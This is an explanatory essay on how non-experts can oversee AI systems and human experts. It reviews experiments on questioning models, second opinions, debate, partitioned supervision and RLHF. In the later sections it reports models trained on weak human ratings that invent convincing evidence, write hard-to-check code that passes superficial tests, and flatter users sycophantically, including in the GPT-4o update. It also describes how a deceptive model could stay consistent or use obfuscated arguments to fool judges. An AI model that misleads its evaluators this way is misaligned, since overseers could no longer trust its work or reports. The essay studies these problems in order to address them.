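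Before the conversation, half of the participants read an argument by the model for each of the two answers, much like a single round of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. But when the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, and there was no sign that they were less accurate when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also made people less confident in the model generally. Since the model was usually right, the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average.

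### How people caught the model's mistakes

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people found the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The person found a contradiction, combined information from several questions, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
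| The person apparently chose the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer or looked it up against the rules | 2 |

Skillful questioning therefore explains at most 40 successes in 192 attempts, or about 21%. The instructions had suggested resetting the model and asking again, because it tended not to contradict itself within a conversation. They also suggested asking separately whether each answer was true, leaving out the answer choices, or asking for an explanation and then testing individual facts from it in a new conversation.

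Suppose a non-expert asks an assistant whether her router is safe, and it says yes because remote access is off by default. If she then asks in a new conversation which routers have remote access on by default, and the assistant lists hers, she won't know which answer is right, but she will know not to rely on the first. This is useful if she can then call an engineer.

The method depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may repeat it in every conversation, and one that is trying to deceive may also give consistent answers. In both cases the questioner would find no contradiction and might become more confident in the wrong answer. Newer models are likely to contradict themselves less often, and the contradictions that remain may be harder for a lay person to find.

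The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 could learn from the participants. They showed it a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. One unusually long set of conversations raised its score from 75% to 84.9%, probably because the model had more steps in which to reconsider its answer. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so this method would probably help less today.

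### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in that experiment had little time and no outside sources, which might explain their poor results. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had conscientiously done a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, another OpenAI model from 2023. The answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers then searched the internet for about 20 minutes without using AI.

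Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one example, the model had to choose between two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry". Its list included looking up the words *klaku* and *krixa*, which it had translated as "cry" and "scream" in its explanation. This seems like good advice, since a dictionary could settle the matter.

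| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, without research | 75% |
| The model's answer, then research | 74% |
| The model's answer, then research with its guidance | 73% |
| Research without any AI (ten people) | 73% |

After roughly 1,700 hours of research, the 106 participants did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. The guidance did not help. Among the first 67 to finish, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

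Weak guidance is part of the explanation. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But whenever the model was wrong, at least one suggestion on its list seemed likely to help. A non-expert given six suggestions still has to work out which one matters, and Wentworth's buyer has much the same problem.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. An explanation can contain several true statements and one fatal error, and a person who confirms the true statements may feel she has checked the whole thing. The extra money for right answers did not prevent this overconfidence.

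Bias may not be the only cause. Some questions may have been difficult because the most accessible websites pointed to the wrong answer, which could mislead an unbiased reader too. The ten people who worked without AI would be a useful comparison, but they are too few to tell. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This may mean that a few people research better when they start without an answer, or just that the ten included two very good researchers.

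Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people usually lowered its score. A lay principal with no expert to consult may therefore find it hard to do better than accepting a reliable model's answers. But doing so doesn't protect her from the model's wrong answers or let her find out whether the model is reliable.

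### Critiques that point to a particular fault

Research questions tell people where to look. A model can also write a critique that names a specific fault in the work. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person may struggle to find a subtle bug in a large program, but checking a possible bug that another model has pointed out is much easier.

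William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries in 2022, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and colleagues extended the approach to code in 2024. Their models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Unlike a programmer, a shop owner cannot rule out an imaginary bug by reading the code, and might ask for a repair that breaks something.

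A critique helps a lay principal most when it comes with a test she can do herself, without reading any code or settings. "The router's management interface is exposed" would mean little to the aunt, but an assistant could tell her to turn off her phone's Wi-Fi, type in a particular address and see whether the router's login page appeared. If it did, she would know that a stranger could reach the page too. Similarly, a model could tell a shop owner to change one digit in a booking's web address and see whether another customer's details came up.

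This answers part of Wentworth's objection, because the buyer no longer has to know which problems to look for, but it cannot show that no problems remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of booking pages are sound and that a critic finds 70% of the serious faults in the rest without raising false alarms. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that a page is sound rises to 93%. If the critic finds only 20% of the faults, perhaps because it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the page, the chance rises to only 83%, and the owner cannot tell from a clean report which kind of critic they have.

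Models may also be worse critics than their other abilities suggest. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which language models often failed to find an input that would expose a subtly wrong program, even when they could solve the problem themselves. Newer models may be much better at this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can do a task can also check it.

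### When the model should call an expert

Most of this evidence comes from models several generations old. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who consulted a modern frontier model that chose which answer to defend. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight methods in production.

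Researchers have tested newer models in a related arrangement, in which a person checks only some of the work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A rule then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

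Two of the systems, based on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, the GPT-5.4 system needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, and the Sonnet 5 system needed review of 29.6%. The amount of supervision a system needs therefore depends both on its accuracy and on whether the people in charge can tell which cases are likely to be wrong.

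The reviewers in this arrangement are experts, so it does not show that a lay person can check the work. It does suggest that she could take on the more manageable job of deciding when to pay for an expert. A shop owner might accept her coding agent's changes to the colors and opening hours, and hire a programmer whenever a change affects passwords or customers' addresses. She could also ask the agent to tell her when it is unsure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how able the overseer is, and whether she can do anything about them. An expert on call would help with all three, but only if the agent's warnings or the owner's own rules led her to call about the right change.

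## Second opinions, debate and divided expertise

Calling an expert may not help the aunt if the expert and her nephew disagree. Suppose she pays a network engineer to look at the router, and the engineer says it is unsafe but her nephew insists it is fine. Both know more about routers than she does, and she has to decide which to believe.

In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons for such a choice while remaining a novice. The question goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind", but Goldman thinks this goes too far. The aunt may not share the engineer's reasons for thinking the router unsafe, but she can have reasons to believe they are good.

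She could also try to settle the question herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, and their credentials, interests and track records.

### What a novice can learn about two experts

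The aunt cannot judge most of what the engineer and her nephew say about routers, but she can watch how they argue. If the engineer has an answer to each of the nephew's points and he has none to the engineer's, the engineer probably knows more. Goldman accepts this as evidence, though not as proof. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so for them smoothness is probably even weaker evidence of knowledge.

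Credentials show that other experts were satisfied with someone's training, so they are only as reliable as those experts' judgment. A whole profession can certify its members in methods that do not work. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. The aunt should still ask whether the engineer sells the security device she recommends. But her nephew has nothing to sell and is wrong anyway, so a lack of bias does not show that an expert is competent.

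Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of who is an expert. A novice cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack. Similarly, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repairs keep working. Once a novice has identified a few experts this way, she can also place some trust in the people they train or recommend.

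The aunt can use her nephew's record to judge whether he can fix a printer, but not whether he can secure a router. Even when a record exists, a novice may not be able to get it. Goldman gives the example of a juror who hears two rival expert witnesses and cannot research their past cases.

### When agreement counts

The aunt could also ask more people, and three other technicians might say that the router is unsafe. Goldman shows that whether she should then side with the majority depends on how they reached their opinions.

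Suppose that expert X says the router is unsafe and expert Y agrees. The strength of their combined evidence is a product of two likelihood ratios:

[P(X says unsafe if it is) / P(X says unsafe if it is not)] × [P(Y agrees with X if it is unsafe) / P(Y agrees with X if it is not)]

If Y repeats whatever X says, Y agrees with X whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities in the second bracket are then 1, and the agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman compares such people to a guru's followers, a thousand of whom provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

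For illustration, suppose the aunt initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the router is unsafe, and that engineers call 80% of unsafe routers and 20% of safe ones unsafe.

| Who says the router is unsafe | Chance that it is |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 80% |
| One engineer, and a colleague who repeats her opinion | 80% |
| One engineer, and a colleague who does some checking (agrees in 90% of cases when she is right and 60% when she is wrong) | 86% |
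| Two engineers who examined it independently | 94% |

An opinion is therefore worth something even if it is only partly independent. The colleague need not start from scratch, but he must have some chance of noticing the engineer's mistake. To get a useful second opinion, the aunt should avoid telling the second engineer what the first one said.

A smaller group of experts can also outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman notes that experts in the same field often learn from the same people, so a novice should not assume that their opinions are independent. Likewise, a shop owner who asks two copies of one AI model whether her booking page is secure gets little evidence from the second answer, because the second copy will probably agree with the first whether or not the first is right. Models from different companies may be more independent,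 but they have learned from much of the same text and could share some of its errors.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something. For example, if the aunt knows nothing about the engineer, learning that several other technicians always follow the engineer's advice may help her, since they may have had good reasons for choosing whom to follow.

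### Telling a repair shop about another opinion

Customers can get a second opinion to compare diagnoses, or mention one to a seller in the hope of more honest treatment. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, tested whether mentioning one works. They damaged two memory modules in otherwise perfect desktop computers, so that the machines would not start, and sent seven undercover customers to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Every customer said they had bought the computer used and it did not start. Some added that another shop had already found a hardware problem, which in one version was supposedly beyond repair.

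| What the customer said about another shop | Shops that fixed the computer | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 33 | €189 |
| It had found a hardware problem | 23 of 34 | €212 |
| It had found a hardware problem that nobody could repair | 27 of 34 | €242 |

The table leaves out two shops that dealt only with software. The success rates do not differ significantly. Customers who mentioned another opinion paid about 20% more on average, and the increase was clearest when the supposed diagnosis was wrong.

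Bindra and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, shops may already assume that any customer could go elsewhere. Second, a customer who has tried another shop and still has a broken computer may seem likely to accept the next offer, so the shop can charge more. She may also seem inexperienced, especially if she repeats a wrong diagnosis. The experiment did not test either explanation, and some shops may have spent more time on a computer that another technician had supposedly given up on.

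The experiment also shows a competence problem that the loose memory modules had hidden. About a quarter of the shops could not fix the computer, although the researchers' IT department expected an expert to find the fault in under ten minutes. Bindra and colleagues blame a lack of skill, because almost anyone can open a repair shop in Germany. If failures at different shops were independent, trying a second shop would leave only about 7% of customers with a broken computer.

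### A healthy tooth and 180 dentists

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017; journal version 2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel tested the effect of a pending second opinion. They sent the same man, in his twenties, to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray. He had slight decay on the surface of a tooth, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed that it did not need a filling. At half of the visits, he said he had uploaded the X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply.

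Dentists recommended at least one unnecessary filling on 26 of the 90 ordinary visits and 24 of the 90 visits on which the patient mentioned the website. The difference is far too small to show that the warning worked. The result was similar whether he dressed as a student or in an expensive suit. However, among dentists who weren't told about the website, those who saw the suit recommended fewer fillings.

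Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may have doubted that the patient would learn much from the website, or felt able to justify their recommendation whatever the patient found there. Some may also have misread the X-ray. A dentist who believes a tooth needs filling has no reason to change the recommendation just because another dentist might see it. The same is true of the aunt's nephew, who believed the router was secure.

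The patient could have learned more from other signs. Patients waited an average of about six working days for an appointment with dentists who recommended unnecessary fillings, and almost ten with the rest. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, were also less likely to recommend unnecessary fillings. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that dentists with unfilled appointments have more reason to find work, and that people who follow one rule are more likely to follow others.

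### When to get a second opinion anyway

Neither experiment tested whether patients or customers do better by getting a second opinion and comparing it with the first. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate when this would be worth the money. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need a filling, and dentists always notice when a patient needs one. If dentists also recommend fillings to 28% of the healthy patients, as in the experiment, 196 of the 496 patients who receive a recommendation, or about 40%, should refuse it.

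If all 496 visit another dentist and the errors are independent, the second dentist will clear 72% of the 196 healthy patients, or about 141. The average unnecessary treatment would have cost 535 Swiss francs, so this saves roughly 75,000 francs. The extra visits cost 93 francs each, or 46,000 in total. Second opinions are therefore worthwhile here, and remain so until about 47% of patients need a filling. If each visit also takes time and trouble worth 50 francs, the limit falls to 32%.

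Dentists' errors may be less independent than assumed, because a shadow on an X-ray could mislead many dentists in the same way. But the dentists in the experiment often disagreed about details, and across all their cost estimates they recommended fillings in 13 different teeth. A patient whose two dentists name different teeth knows that something is wrong, even if he cannot read an X-ray. Goldman makes a related point about track records. A correct answer is better evidence of expertise when a guess among the many possible answers would probably have been wrong.

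A lay principal should therefore ask each expert an open question, such as what is wrong with the router, without telling the second what the first said. If both mention remote access, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if both answer "yes" when she asks whether the router is unsafe.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Two experts who never meet leave the aunt to compare their opinions herself. In a debate, each also tries to show her what is wrong with the other's case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a way of supervising AI in 2018. In a simple version, it works as follows:

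1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two copies of a model each argue for a different answer.
3. They take turns presenting evidence and criticizing each other's arguments.
4. The judge picks the more convincing answer.
5. In training, the winner receives a reward, so both copies learn to argue in ways that persuade the judge.

Recchia and colleagues explain that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. One model might tell the aunt that her router is safe because it has a strong password. The other can reply that strangers can reach the login page and tell her how to check this with her phone, so that the first model has to deny something she can see for herself.

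The advantage could disappear if the false argument is long enough. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a case from many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but the honest debater cannot find it, and the judge sees only that nobody has refuted the case. Goldman's novice would be misled in the same way, because she treats an unanswered argument as a sign of expertise.

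### Earlier experiments with debate

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate on hard questions about long texts. The human debaters had read the text, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges answered 84% of the questions correctly after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

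*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models on the same kind of task. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% when they had to answer without the text or any help. When weaker language models served as judges, they scored 76% and 48%.

They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. If the consultant has the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is:

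½ × P(accept a right answer) + ½ × [1 − P(accept a wrong answer)]

Consider an invented example in which a judge hears a consultant who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. If she accepts 90% of a weak consultant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, her accuracy is 75%. If a stronger consultant raises these figures to 98% and 80%, she accepts almost every right answer, but her accuracy falls to 59% because she also accepts twice as many wrong ones. A lay principal who hears only one persuasive agent faces the same danger if the agent may be arguing for something false.

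The reading tasks favored debate in that the judges lacked the text but could understand a quotation from it, whereas the aunt could look at the router's settings and still not understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was just less able.

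All three experiments used people or models that current systems have long since surpassed, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how well debate works today. The results also depend on what debate is compared with. A real assistant normally chooses its own answer and is usually right, so a judge who always agrees with it can do well. Recchia and colleagues report that both they and Kenton's team found this arrangement, called open consultancy, hard to beat reliably.

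Another comparison, double consultancy, gives the judge a separate argument for each answer but no rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest of the alternatives tried in a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to debate. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come simply from hearing both sides. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, hearing both sides also helped people catch the model's mistakes.

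### Newer work on debate

Sudhir and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, criticize ordinary consultancy as a benchmark. They propose measuring how strongly a method encourages a model to tell the truth instead of deceiving the judge, as well as how often the judge is right. The difference matters for training because a judge could reach the right answer in most debates while still giving the debaters a reason to lie in the cases where lies work.

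Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is true. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, an honest model can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof does not show that important real arguments meet this condition, or that a human judge would act as the proof requires.

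Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows, measuring ability with the Elo ratings used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger side normally wins about ten games in eleven. They estimated that oversight at this gap would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, compared with 9–14% in three other games. Even debate would fail almost half the time, so a principal could not rely on it as a safeguard.

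### Specialists who can only rule answers out

In a debate, one judge still has to decide the whole question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the job among specialists, none of whom could do all of it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not a heart condition. Yin and colleagues call this a complementary label, meaning one that names a wrong answer.

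Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random per question and ask whether the answer in that person's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer, but a no rules out only that one. They compare the specialists' judgments with the AI system's answers.

The "no" labels alone are enough to estimate the system's accuracy, A. When the system is right, its answer can never be the one that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. The chance that the two coincide is therefore 1/(K − 1). If h is the share of all these questions on which the system gives the ruled-out answer, then:

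h = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)h

Suppose a system chooses among four diagnoses for each of 300 patients, and specialists have ruled out one of the four for each patient. The system gives the ruled-out diagnosis for 30 patients, so h is 10%. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, which specialists can calculate without establishing the correct diagnosis for any patient.

The estimate is less precise than one from full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, the researchers need this many complementary labels:

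n × [1 + (K − 2)/A]

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, the researchers would need almost four times as many labels as full answers. In the example, 300 labels give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. With ten options, they would need more than 12 times as many labels.

The method also depends on the specialists being right. If 5% of their rejections in the example had ruled out the correct diagnosis, the same system would appear about 61% accurate instead of 70%. The list of possible diagnoses must include the correct one, and producing such a list is often the hard part of a real diagnosis. The researchers must also choose specialists at random, so they cannot send each patient to the one who seems most relevant.

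A patient cannot tell from an overall accuracy of 70% whether to believe a particular diagnosis. The specialists have caught 30 mistakes, but the estimate implies that about 60 more remain among the other 270 patients. Yin and colleagues also improved an AI agent's performance by using the estimate to choose between designs. The method is therefore better suited to a company testing or training a system than to someone who has to act on one answer. It also suggests asking experts who cannot assess a whole piece of work what they can confidently say is wrong with it.

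### Models as judges of safety research

Experts sometimes disagree about what good work is. For example, they disagree about which AI safety research is worth doing. If companies automate this research, they may need to leave that decision to models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could judge research proposals in place of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model being tested has to pick the one that researcher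 preferred.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Fable 5 was therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

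The human figure of 68% agreement counts only strongly confident judgments made after discussion. The researchers agreed 53% of the time when they compared proposals for the same question before any discussion and with any level of confidence. If each pair had a correct choice and two researchers each found it 80% of the time, independently, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. But they would also agree often if they shared mistaken ideas about good research. Goldman warns that a novice will find it hard to detect a bias that affects a whole field. The same is true of a model that learns from the field's judgments.

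Some of the models' mistakes came from paying too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. A lay principal could check for this herself by giving an assistant two repair quotes in one order and then the other. If its preference depends on the order, she should not rely on it.

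A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% on its lowest reasoning setting and 60% on its highest.

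## Training models on the judgments of people who cannot judge

A judge who picks the wrong side in a debate makes a single mistake, but a model trained on thousands of such decisions can learn to do whatever won the judges over and keep doing it in every later job. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that the crowdsourced ratings that companies use to train language models often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each rating.

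### From a rating to a reward

Suppose a developer wants to improve a coding model by using shop owners' opinions of the booking pages it builds:

1. The model builds several pages for each request.
2. Shop owners try the pages and give a thumbs-up to those that work.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which pages an owner would approve.
4. The developer adjusts the coding model so that it becomes more likely to build pages with high predicted approval and less likely to build the others.
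5. The developer repeats this many times.

Nobody in this process checks whether a page protects customers' addresses. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. R* is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. R-human is the rating a person gives, and R-train is the reward used in training, which usually comes from a model that imitates those ratings. Training increases R-train. If the owners approve every page that takes bookings, a secure page and an insecure one get the same reward, so training does not favour the secure one. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive and the owners are honest about what they like.

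### When the cue stops separating good work from bad

In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 software jobs were good, and the program worked in 95% of the good jobs and 60% of the bad ones. By the odds formula, a customer who saw the program work could be about 86% sure the job was good. Suppose developers then train the model on the approval of customers who approve every program that works. The training raises the share of bad jobs with a working program from 60% to 95% but produces no more good jobs.

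| Out of 100 jobs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good jobs with a working program | 76 | 76 |
| Bad jobs with a working program | 12 | 19 |
| Jobs that customers approve | 88 | 95 |
| Chance that an approved job is good | 86% | 80% |

Bad jobs now produce a working program as often as good ones do, so a customer who sees the program work should be 80% sure that the job is good, the same as before she ran it. A failure is no longer evidence of a bad job either, because four of the five programs that still fail come from good jobs. Meanwhile, the developer sees approval rise from 88% to 95%.

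Real improvement could produce the same approval figure. 95% of the programs would still work if the training also raised the number of good jobs from 80 to 90, but a customer could then be 90% sure that each job was good. She would be better off than before the training, even though running the program had become useless as a test. Neither she nor the developer could tell from the approvals which of the two had happened.

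The average reward shows why training might favor the wrong kind of progress. If g is the share of good jobs, and a and b are the shares of good and bad jobs that produce a working program, the average reward is:

g × a + (1 − g) × b

At the start, raising g from 80% to 90% would add 3.5 percentage points to the reward, while raising b from 60% to 95% would add 7. Raising g may also be harder to learn. The gain from turning a bad job into a good one is proportional to a − b, so as b approaches a, the training gradually becomes less able to improve the work, until it cannot improve it at all.

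### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge the program, and could run it and write their own tests. None of these people were quite lay principals, but they didn't have time to check everything.

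For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they imitated students in a pilot study, who had written two or three simple tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest.

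The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer or program. It covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

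Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

When it defended a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so the students relied more on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the results.

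Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The people in the original experiments did accept more wrong work, so the results still suggest what a model can do when its reward is badly flawed. But they are poor evidence of how often, or how strongly, ordinary training has this effect.

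Other studies have found that people favor agreement when they rate responses, and agreement is easy for a model to produce. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made a model less truthful. This tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy.

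It also spoils one of the few checks that need no expertise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 4–11% of cases, although the question contains no new information. A user who sees the answer change may think she has caught a mistake, when the model may only have responded to her doubt.

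### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been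 limiting sycophancy. This early assessment included no figures, so it does not establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in this round of testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

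The trial was unlikely to show whether the training had gone well. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, so a good result with users was not independent evidence. The expert testers judged the model by something other than whether it pleased them, and their complaint, though vague, turned out to be the better evidence.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try new models early.

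OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related remedy, simulating hindsight. Waiting for a later judgment should help when people eventually find out how things went, as they might after following bad advice to quit a job. It would do little for a credence good. The aunt may be just as satisfied with her router after three years as on the first afternoon, so a model trained on her long-term satisfaction would still learn nothing about remote access.

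### Training a model to make its work easier to check

Developers could also reward a model for work that a weaker judge can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this with grade-school math problems. The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes and took longer. Rewarding correctness therefore does not keep work readable, even when the developer can measure correctness perfectly.

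Their alternative uses a small model called a verifier and a larger one called a prover, and repeats two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They train the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

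The researchers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learns from the tricks that fooled it last time. In the software example, this is like showing customers the bad programs that fooled them and training them to look for something else.

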